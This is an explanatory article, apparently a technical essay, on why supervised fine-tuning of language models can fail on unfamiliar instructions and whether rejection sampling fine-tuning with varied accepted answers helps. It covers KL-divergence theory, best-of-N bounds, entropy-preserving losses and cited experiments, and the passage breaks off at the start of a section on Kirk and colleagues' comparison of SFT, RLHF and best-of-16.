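# Why language models fine-tuned on fixed examples can fail on new instructions, and whether varied rejection sampling helps

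## Fine-tuning on examples, new instructions and rejection sampling

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to turn a language model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a written answer, and train the model to make those answers more probable. The pairs usually stay the same throughout training, with one answer to each instruction. The trained model often handles instructions like those in the training set well but does worse on different ones. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is one proposed remedy. A model writes several answers to each instruction, a program or a second model selects the good ones, and the developers run SFT on the selection. Training on many different good answers is meant to make the model depend less on particular wordings and so handle new instructions better.

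### How supervised fine-tuning works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. That alone does not make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that may continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany, since a list of questions is a plausible piece of text. Developers therefore train the model on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with answers from a person or another model. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 of them for InstructGPT in 2022. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written.

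Call the instruction X and the tokens of the answer Y₁ to Y_T. In the notation of Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, SFT minimises the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and D for the set of demonstrations. At each position the model receives the instruction and the demonstration's own tokens up to that point, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Only the probability of the token that actually comes next in the demonstration enters the loss. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −ln(0.36), or about 1.02. Once training has raised them to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, it is about 0.17. Another correct answer in other words contributes nothing to the sum. Since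 probabilities add up to one, whatever the written answer gains, all other answers, right and wrong, lose between them.

Fine-tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining, except that developers normally leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum. Leaving them out may increase overfitting. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) cites work that links this practice to overfitting on patterns in the answers, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports less overfitting on small training sets when the loss includes the instruction.

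Training may go through the whole set of examples more than once, and each pass (an epoch) makes the same wordings more probable. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracks the score of Meta's Llama-3-8B epoch by epoch. Developers also update the model's weights in smaller steps than in pretraining. Lambert reports that the open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

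### A request with two steps

A model fine-tuned almost entirely on single-step instructions can fail when a user asks for two steps. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, using 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They told each model to repeat the question and then answer it, and checked by hand which steps it carried out, correctly or not. Llama-3-8B after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 mostly single-step instructions, carried out both steps for 27 questions, only one (usually the answer) for 48, and neither for 25. The same pretrained model fine-tuned on a version of Alpaca with multi-step instructions carried out both steps for 95.

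A model overfits when it learns features of its training set that do not hold outside it. If every training example asks for a single step, a model that does one thing and stops gives the same answers as a model that does everything the user wants. Both have the same loss, so training does not favour the more useful habit.

This failure is different from forgetting, though the two are easily confused. The pretrained Llama-3-8B had managed both steps in only 7 cases, so SFT on Alpaca improved on the pretrained model, though far less than other data could have. Better answers may also account for part of the gain in this comparison, because in Hu and colleagues' automatic pipeline a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote new answers along with the new instructions.

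### What makes an instruction new

A test is in-distribution when its instructions come from the same source as the training instructions, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different source. Out-of-distribution instructions can differ from the training instructions slightly or greatly, so it helps to identify what differs in each test.

The mildest change is new wording, where different people write requests for familiar kinds of task. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) generated their in-distribution test by the same procedure as the training instructions. They also used AlpacaEval, which draws on several public sets of instructions and dialogues. AlpacaEval has a different mix of topics too, so it doesn't test the effect of wording alone.

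Requests can also have a new structure, as in the repeat-then-answer experiment. Kirk and colleagues wrote a set of such sequential instructions, in which later steps often build on earlier ones. *The SIFo Benchmark* (2024) chains its steps so that only the last result needs checking, and all the models of that time struggled with it. Multi-turn conversations and tasks for software agents are also in this category.

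Changing the rules gives some symbol or command in a familiar-looking request a new meaning. For example, a king in a card puzzle might count as 13 when it counted as 10 in training. This shows unusually clearly whether a model has learned to read the rules or has memorized the old solutions, because only a model that reads the rules will adjust.

A new domain changes the subject matter but not the skill. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Hou and colleagues tested a larger shift, training models on mathematics problems and testing them on twelve tasks that include science questions, action planning and multilingual reasoning.

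These changes often occur together, and a low score does not show which one caused it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model that did poorly on the rest of a test suite after SFT on one task. The paper interprets this as the model having become fixed on the format of its training answers, so that it could no longer produce the formats the other tests needed. If so, the low score reflects format more than knowledge.

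### Three outcomes that the literature mixes

In research on fine-tuning, "generalisation" can mean the score on new instructions or the generalisation gap, which is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. Kirk and colleagues report both. The gap is of little use alone, because a model that scores 40 on familiar requests and 38 on unfamiliar ones has a smaller gap than one that scores 80 and 65, but is worse at both.

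Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the model had before fine-tuning, and researchers measure it on tasks that fine-tuning did not cover. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss "poor generalization" in its abstract. This common usage is confusing because a model can forget nothing and still fail on a new request, as Llama-3-8B did with its two steps.

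The variety of a model's output is a separate property again. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and measured how much the answers to the same input differed, and separately how much answers to different inputs differed. One simple measure appears in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026). Take the sets A and B of adjacent word pairs in two correct answers, and compute the Jaccard distance

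$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical texts score 0 and texts with no word pair in common score 1. "The sum is five" and "the sum equals five" share one of their five distinct word pairs, so they score 0.8. The measure's weakness is that it counts a change of wording as readily as a change of method.

In practice, a model can do well on one of the three outcomes and less well on another. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports hardly any forgetting, with an average on four general tests of 56.1 before SFT and 55.9 after. But on 1,000 new problems from the same source as the training data, plain SFT scored 42.4% and the best variant scored 51.8%, a room for improvement that the general tests alone would not have shown.

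Fixing one problem can worsen another. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* added a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The penalty protected older language-processing skills but substantially hurt open-ended answers. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers and training makes those with high reward more likely. One of its models gained 6.1 and 7.3 points on two instruction-following tests with unfamiliar constraints, but scores on some general benchmarks fell.

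*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared a mathematics model with versions of it trained with SFT and then RL. Both stages reduced the variety of answers, RL much more sharply, but RL also made the first attempt more likely to succeed. So the variety of a model's answers doesn't prove whether it will succeed or fail on new instructions.

### Where rejection sampling fine-tuning came from

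The present form of the method dates from 2022 and 2023. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, questions with known answers and a few worked examples. The model wrote one chain of reasoning per question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process. A question that the model never solves yields no training example, so they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. GPT-J trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% when it was fine-tuned to output answers directly.

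In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to conversation. Because conversation has no answer key, they scored answers with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give each answer a number. LLaMA-7B's mean reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.772 after SFT to 2.294 with RAFT, compared with 2.077 with PPO, a common RL algorithm. The held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the result covers only requests similar to those in training.

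The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. To sample from a difficult distribution, a statistician draws from an easier one and rejects some of the draws by a rule. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert compares good answers to the target distribution, the current model to the easier one, and the reward model to the rule that filters the draws. The analogy is close if a checker keeps every correct answer, because the remaining answers follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. It is looser when developers keep only the highest-scoring answer.

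### The procedure, step by step

The developers first choose instructions. Reusing the ones from SFT is simplest, but Lambert warns that it can cause some overfitting.

A model then writes k answers to each prompt. Its raw scores for possible next tokens are divided by a number called the temperature before being converted to probabilities. Near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most probable token. At 1 it follows the model's own probabilities, and above 1 it picks rare tokens more often. Dong and colleagues used k between 8 and 32 and temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. At k = 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward slightly, from 2.198 to 2.143, and increased the number of distinct word pairs in the trained model's output from about 109,000 to 118,000.

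Zelikman and colleagues, by contrast, found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 produced more answers that were right for the wrong reasons, and that training on these made the model worse. Their filter checked only the final answer, so a random guess on a five-way multiple-choice question would pass one time in five. How much variety a developer can use without harming the model seems to depend on how much flawed reasoning the filter catches.

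Scoring comes next, either by a reward model or by a verifier, a program or rule that checks correctness. After that the developers must decide what to accept. Lambert works through an example with five instructions and four answers each, with these rewards:

| Instruction | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
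| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the best answer to each instruction keeps answers scoring 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so even the fifth instruction stays in the set, though its best answer is mediocre. Taking the best five overall drops the fifth instruction and keeps two answers to the third. A threshold of 0.75 would leave three answers and none for instructions 1 and 5. Ranking within each instruction keeps the full range of instructions, while a threshold maintains quality but tends to remove the hard cases. A verifier that answers yes or no already acts as a threshold. With a graded reward, the threshold is another setting to tune, and *B-STaR* (2024) varied it together with the temperature.

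Each additional sampled answer tends to improve the best one by less. For rewards bounded by B, Dong and colleagues show that the best of k answers exceeds the average answer by at most √(½B² log k) in expectation. Going from 8 samples to 32 raises that limit by only 29%. At a temperature of 0.85, their measured rewards were 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329 for k of 8, 16 and 32. The variety of the trained model's output showed no steady trend as k increased, which is unsurprising because they kept one answer per instruction for every k.

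Many developers next remove near-duplicates, and the rule they choose affects how varied the remaining examples are. *EvolveSearch* (2025), on training a web-search agent, describes discarding attempts below a reward threshold and then keeping only the attempt with the most tool calls for each query, with the stated aim of diversity. This stops easy queries from crowding out the rest, but it also removes every alternative answer to the same query.

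Developers can train on the accepted answers alone or mix them with the original demonstrations or other material. According to Lambert's textbook, DeepSeek used about three parts reasoning problems to one part general queries at this stage of training R1.

Ordinary SFT follows, starting from either the original pretrained model or the current one. Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original model in every round to avoid overfitting. Dong and colleagues continued from the current model, training for two epochs per round on 2,048 prompts. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) combines the two approaches by improving the current model round by round with k = 32, collecting the best answers along the way, and then training afresh from the starting checkpoint with added measures against forgetting.

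The loop ends when scores level off. In *RAFT*, that took 10 to 12 rounds with k = 16 or 32, and 15 to 18 rounds with k = 8.

### Choosing an answer and training on it

Papers also use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The model writes N answers to each request, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. RFT does its repeated sampling during training, and afterwards the model writes only one answer per request. Kirk and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, with N = 16 and a temperature of 0.7, to find out whether the benefits of RL came from the reward model or from the kind of training.

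If best-of-16 does well on unfamiliar requests, then the 16 samples include good answers and the reward model can pick them out. This doesn't establish whether a model trained on selected answers to familiar requests would write good answers to unfamiliar ones, which can only be found out by training the model and testing it.

### Four sources of variety

When a paper credits "diverse data" for an improvement, the variety may have come from any of four places.

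Developers can keep several accepted answers to each instruction. Hou and colleagues built training sets with 1, 2, 4 and 8 answers per mathematics question. The number of training examples grows in proportion, so an improvement may come from having more examples unless the experimenters hold the total constant.

Researchers can draw the answers from several models, as Hou and colleagues did by mixing answers from a larger model with answers from an RL-trained version of the model under study. This adds other styles and methods, but it also makes the data less like what the trained model would write itself. Data from the model being trained, in its current state or close to it, are called on-policy data. Answers from another model can still give better results. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B on selected answers from LLaMA-7B and got a reward of 0.739, against 0.210 with its own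 answers. *Llama 2* (2023) also reports fine-tuning smaller models on answers from the largest one.

Repeated rounds are another source of variety, since the model's answers change as it is trained. *EvolveSearch* pools attempts from the current and earlier rounds, though its stated aim is to use the data efficiently. Later answers are not guaranteed to be more varied, however, and a model trained on the answers it already gives most often may well produce a narrower range of them.

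The remaining source of variety is more instructions, which rejection sampling does not supply. A model trained on eight accepted answers to a single-step request has still not seen a request with two steps. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varied prompts, together with answers that spell out the reasoning, are enough for plain SFT to generalise well.

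## What theory predicts for fixed answers and sampled answers

Fine-tuning on examples moves a model's probabilities towards those of the training answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far they have to go. It compares two distributions over the possible answers y to one instruction x. For a target q and a model p it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

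With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. The forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), is large when the model assigns little probability to answers that are common in the target. The reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), is large when the model often gives answers that are rare in the target.

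### One written answer as the target

SFT minimises the forward KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, show this by splitting the loss for one instruction into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)$$

The entropy H(q) measures how spread out the target is. Training changes p but not q, so it can reduce only the KL term.

Ideally, q would be the distribution of all good answers to the instruction. Developers usually have only one written answer, y*, so they in effect estimate that distribution from a single sample. The estimate gives y* probability 1 and everything else probability 0, and the divergence becomes −log p(y*|x), the ordinary SFT loss for one demonstration. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that this loss treats each token in the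 written answer as the only right one, although a prompt may allow several correct lines of reasoning, phrasings and styles.

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) work out how training affects the alternative tokens at a single position. Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the written answer contains the third. One training step changes the tokens' raw scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Each alternative's score falls in proportion to its current probability, whether or not it would have been a good continuation. Training on "I like coffee", for example, lowers the score of "tea" along with every other alternative to "coffee". These changes shrink as "coffee" becomes more probable, but they reach zero only when the alternatives have no probability left. Real fine-tuning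 stops well before that point, though each further pass over the same answers continues to lower the alternatives.

### The target when a checker accepts samples

Suppose instead that the model writes many answers and a verifier gives each one r = 1 if it is correct and r = 0 if it is not. Developers who keep the correct ones are sampling from

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

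As Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out, Z is the acceptance rate, the share of the model's answers that pass. The filter removes wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. For every accepted answer the ratio p*/p equals 1/Z, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=-\log Z$$

A model that passes 90% of the time is 0.11 nats from this target, and one that passes half the time is 0.69 nats away. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other distribution made up only of correct answers is closer to the original model. The argument is short. If q contains only accepted answers, then

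$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)-\log Z$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when q is p*.

Rejection sampling depends on the model already giving some correct answers. At a pass rate of 1%, developers need about 100 samples for each accepted answer, and at a pass rate of zero they get no answers to train on. A written answer can contain something the model would never have produced. Zelikman and colleagues had to give GPT-J hints because it never solved some of their questions unaided.

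### A worked example

Suppose a model gives four possible answers to an instruction, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Only D is bad. The developers can then build several different targets from the same instruction:

| Training data | Target for A, B, C, D | KL from the model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The written answer C alone | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2.30 |
| B alone | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.20 |
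| All accepted samples | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11, 0 | 0.11 |
| A, B and C once each | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.30 |

C is a good answer that the model gives only 10% of the time, so training on C alone requires a shift of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Most of that shift comes from taking probability away from A and B, which are also good answers and together held 80% of the model's probability. Training on all accepted samples only removes probability from D, the bad answer, which requires a shift of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats.

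Removing duplicates raises the KL divergence to 0.30 nats because it changes the target, tripling C's share and reducing A's from 0.56 to 0.33. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, prove that if a higher reward makes acceptance more likely, the accepted samples follow the distribution that maximises a reshaped reward minus a KL penalty. Their experiments use image and molecule generators, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of model. Keeping one copy of each correct answer is one such selection rule, and it makes the reshaped reward higher for rare answers. That may be worth the extra 0.19 nats to a developer who wants variety, but not if C is rare because its reasoning is flawed and it passed the check by luck.

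Real answers are much longer than these, and no single one has a probability near 0.5. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about e⁻⁴⁵. Training the model until it always gives that one answer would move it about 45 nats, even if the model wrote the answer itself. Sampling therefore keeps the distribution of the examples close to the model, although individual examples can be far from it.

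### One accepted answer or several

A common choice in rejection sampling is to keep one accepted answer per instruction, drawn at random. The draw is A with probability 0.56, B with probability 0.33 and C with probability 0.11, which are the probabilities in p*. So although each instruction ends up with a single fixed answer, the expected target is the same as when developers keep every accepted answer. Because the SFT gradient is linear in the target, the average update over many such draws is also the same.

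The variance does differ. If training continues until the model always gives the one answer it drew, the expected move is 1.042 nats instead of 0.105. The difference of 0.937 nats is the entropy of p*, which measures the variety among correct answers that the model has lost. Ten passes over the same draws might move the model that far, but a single pass over a large training set is unlikely to, because draws for related instructions differ and their effects partly cancel out.

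So with the same instructions and checker, training on several random accepted answers can help more than training on one, for two reasons. The updates are less noisy, and the model memorises less of a particular wording over repeated passes. Drawing new samples for each pass would also reduce memorising. The equivalence fails when developers choose the highest-scoring or most unusual answer, because those rules change which answers the model is trained to produce.

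Keeping every accepted answer also changes how much each instruction counts in training. If the model answers every instruction ten times, an instruction with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies nine training examples on average, while one with a pass rate of 0.1 supplies one. Easy instructions then dominate the training set unless developers cap the number of examples per instruction.

### How far best-of-N moves the answers

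With a graded reward, developers often keep only the best of N answers. Let F be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If ties are rare, selection multiplies that answer's probability by about N·Fᴺ⁻¹. At N = 16 an answer at the 99th percentile of reward becomes about 14 times as probable, one at the 90th percentile about 3 times, and the median answer almost disappears. The resulting divergence from the original model has the bound

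$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N\,\|\,p)\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64.

Several earlier papers gave this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence in the worked example. With a pass/fail reward and ties settled at random, best-of-16 gives almost exactly p*, which is 0.11 nats from the original model. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is more typical of long free-form text.

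Reversing the order of the two distributions gives a very different KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists a bound of N − 1 − log N for KL(p ‖ best-of-N), or 12.2 nats at N = 16. This order weights each answer by how often the original model gives it, so below-median answers get half the weight even though best-of-16 almost never gives them.

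Selection on this scale is a small change relative to the improvement it brings. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a single answer from the original model at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 94% at N = 16. However, these results describe the selection procedure, which a model trained on the selected answers only approximates.

### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

SFT on accepted samples is close to reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the gradient of ordinary SFT on one written answer as though the model were sampling answers. The reward is 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and a weight of 1/p(y|x) compensates for how rarely the model would sample that copy. If C is the demonstration in the worked example, nine samples in ten get no reward and the tenth is weighted tenfold. *GFT* concludes that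 SFT amounts to RL with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. The point about variance is a little misleading, since SFT trains on the demonstration directly and doesn't need the model to sample it. The comparison is more useful for showing that A and B get no reward even though they are good answers.

Rejection sampling replaces the exact-match test with the checker, so that A, B and C all earn the reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses a version in which the developers sample until they have a set number of correct answers and then take an SFT step on them. On average, that step follows the gradient of the log of the pass rate:

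$$\nabla\log Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

Standard RL with a pass/fail reward maximises the pass rate, whose gradient is Z times this expression. The two gradients point in the same direction for a single instruction but weight easy and hard instructions differently, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. Keeping all accepted answers from a fixed number of samples per instruction corresponds to the standard RL objective, with its nine-to-one weighting of easy over hard instructions. Collecting the same number of correct answers for each instruction corresponds to maximising the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives hard instructions more weight. Which is better remains open, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* finds no clear justification for the logarithm when an instruction has several correct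 answers.

The equivalence is exact only while the samples come from the current model. RFT usually takes many training steps on one batch, and by the end the model differs from the one that wrote the samples. Zhu and colleagues describe work by Qin and Springenberg that treats SFT as maximising a loose lower bound on the RL objective. The bound comes from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is an accepted answer's new probability divided by its old one. The two sides are equal at the start, when u = 1. Once training has tripled the answer's probability, the left side is 3 and the right side is about 2.10, so the bound is looser. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by reweighting the old samples. Sampling again from the updated model also tightens it, because this resets u to 1.

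This kind of training leaves out rejected answers. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), discarding them keeps the objective bounded above and the training stable, whereas carelessly pushing down the probability of bad answers can make the model fail completely. The drawback is that nothing in the training data identifies D as a mistake, so D becomes less probable only because A, B and C become more probable.

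### Forward and reverse KL in training

RL developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, to limit how far training moves the model. Maximising the reward minus this penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a target proportional to p·exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, that target approaches p*. RL with a weak penalty therefore has nearly the same target as SFT on accepted samples, but SFT minimises the forward KL instead of the reverse. Kruszewski and colleagues classify rejection sampling fine-tuning as forward-KL training on this basis.

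Researchers disagree about how much the direction matters. Li and colleagues note that for language models, whose tokens are discrete, both directions lead to the same solution if nothing else is added to the loss. That is true when the model can match the target exactly. Dymetman argues that in practice it usually can't, and that the two directions then lead to different compromises.

He illustrates this with five answers, three of them correct. The first candidate model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The forward KL from p* is 0.07 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so forward-KL training strongly favors the first, more varied model. Under the RL objective, the second model scores higher when β is below about 0.06, because its five-point gain in accuracy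 outweighs the penalty. The reverse KL to p* itself would be infinite for both, since each gives some probability to wrong answers and p* gives them none.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of methods that range between the forward and reverse KL on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Settings nearer the forward KL solved more theorems given 256 attempts at each, while settings nearer the reverse KL solved more on the first attempt. Their theory plausibly explains why RL narrows a model's answers more than SFT does.

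The forward KL is also usually expected to cause less forgetting, because it penalises a model for abandoning any part of the target. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used bell curves in place of a language model. One curve stood for old knowledge and another for a new task. They trained a model towards the new curve, using samples from that curve for the forward KL and samples from the model itself for the reverse KL. They measured how much of each curve the model's distribution overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

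When the model was a single bell curve, the expectation held narrowly. When overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL. A single curve can't cover both the old knowledge and the new task well, so learning the task erases most of the old knowledge either way. The result changed when the model had two curves, one of them already on the old knowledge. For the same gain on the new task, the forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while the reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one largely intact.

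Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the model with two curves. Their experiments with Llama and Qwen models fit that view, since RL caused less forgetting than SFT. The simulation is still a weak basis for predictions about rejection sampling, because it had no condition that combined the forward KL with the model's own samples, as RFT does. Its forward-KL condition used samples from an outside source, as SFT on written answers does.

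### Changing the loss instead of the answers

If the trouble with SFT is its all-or-nothing target, developers could also soften the target and keep the written answers. Li and colleagues propose a method of this kind called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization). For a data distribution q, its solution minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\gamma H(p)$$

The second term rewards the model for spreading its probability across continuations. The solution is a flattened copy of the data distribution q, proportional to q raised to the power 1/(1+γ). With the paper's setting, this power is 0.7, so the model would assign probabilities of 82% and 18% to two continuations that appear in the data 90% and 10% of the time.

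With one answer per instruction, the data has no spread of answers to flatten, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM makes the same updates as the ordinary loss would if it were applied to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the model gives the written token 0.9 and an alternative 0.1, the sharpened copy has about 0.96 and 0.04. The update then lowers the alternative less than half as much as ordinary SFT would. Once the model clearly favours the written token, GEM's updates are weaker than those of ordinary SFT, and alternatives keep more of their probability.

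Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with answers from several other models. The entropy of the model's outputs was 0.42 after ordinary SFT and 0.76 after GEM. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the SFT model solved 75.5% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts and the GEM model solved 82.5%, while their average success rates on a single attempt were almost the same (32.7% and 32.6%). Across six tests of abilities the model already had, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points with ordinary SFT and 0.3 with GEM. Two simpler remedies, shrinking the weights slightly during training and adding noise to the inputs, left the entropy at 0.41 and 0.43.

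These results concern variety and forgetting. An earlier paper on GEM, *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs*, is more relevant to new instructions. It reports lower perplexity, a sign of less overfitting, and better scores on IFEval, which tests requests with checkable constraints.

Xie and colleagues treat GEM as a way of changing the target through the loss, and rejection sampling as a way of changing it through the data. My four-answer example shows the practical difference.

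Training on an equal mix of a written answer A and the model's existing probabilities would leave the bad answer D with a probability of 0.05, because a softer loss preserves wrong alternatives along with right ones. A checker removes D, but changing the loss requires neither sampling nor a checker, and it works for instructions that the model has never answered correctly. Developers could also combine the two methods.

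### Measured loss of variety

The theory predicts that ordinary SFT narrows a model's answers, and Klypa and Cherednichenko tested this on six models from different developers. They fine-tuned each one on Alpaca and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases among several answers to the same prompt. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more variety. On short prompts that asked the models to follow simple constraints, the scores were:

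| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 27.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 27.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 29.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 17.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |

Overlap rose in all six models after ordinary SFT, and GEM prevented much of the rise. On a second test, story continuation, the pattern held for five of them, but overlap fell from 24.9 to 22.3 in Qwen-3-8B. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the drop to earlier training that led the model to attempt step-by-step reasoning even when asked for a story.

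Some of the variety lost in SFT was probably there because many of the earlier answers were poor. Another language model graded the answers to the short prompts from 0 to 5, and its average grades rose from 2.6–3.9 before SFT to 3.8–4.3 afterwards.

More variety didn't reliably help with mathematics either. All three mathematics models tested solved fewer problems in repeated attempts after GEM than after ordinary SFT on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but more on the harder MinervaMath set. The paper's own loss, TOFU, gives extra weight to tokens that are moderately hard for the model. It raised the share of GSM8K problems that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the average success rate from 60.1% to 46.8%.

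### New instructions lie outside the theory

The accepted-sample target, the best-of-N bound and GEM's flattened target all describe answers to a given instruction. Li and colleagues state that SFT typically does not model the distribution of prompts, and their analysis treats it as constant. None of these results describes how training on one instruction changes the answers to another. That depends on how the model's parameters link the two, so two models that assign identical probabilities to the answers for every training instruction could behave quite differently on a request with an extra step.

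The best-of-N bound holds for a request only if the system selects from N sampled answers to that request. A model trained on the selected answers has no such guarantee for requests outside its training set.

A smaller change in the answers to training instructions may need a smaller change in the model's weights, and so affect its other behaviour less. Li and colleagues found that GEM left the weights closer to their pretrained values than ordinary SFT did, and that the model forgot less. That finding concerns keeping old abilities, though, and staying close to the original model helps with a new instruction only if the original model could already handle it. The pretrained Llama-3-8B usually failed at two-step requests, so a method that kept it close to that behaviour would have preserved the failure.

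## Experiments on unfamiliar instructions

At the ICLR conference in 2024, Kirk and colleagues presented an early and unusually thorough test of how fine-tuned models handle new instructions. They mainly used LLaMA 7B, a model Meta released in 2023 that is much weaker than today's models.

### One model and three methods

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with two methods that add a reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the SFT model further with PPO, using the reward model's scores. Best-of-16 leaves the SFT model unchanged and uses the reward model to select one of 16 sampled answers.

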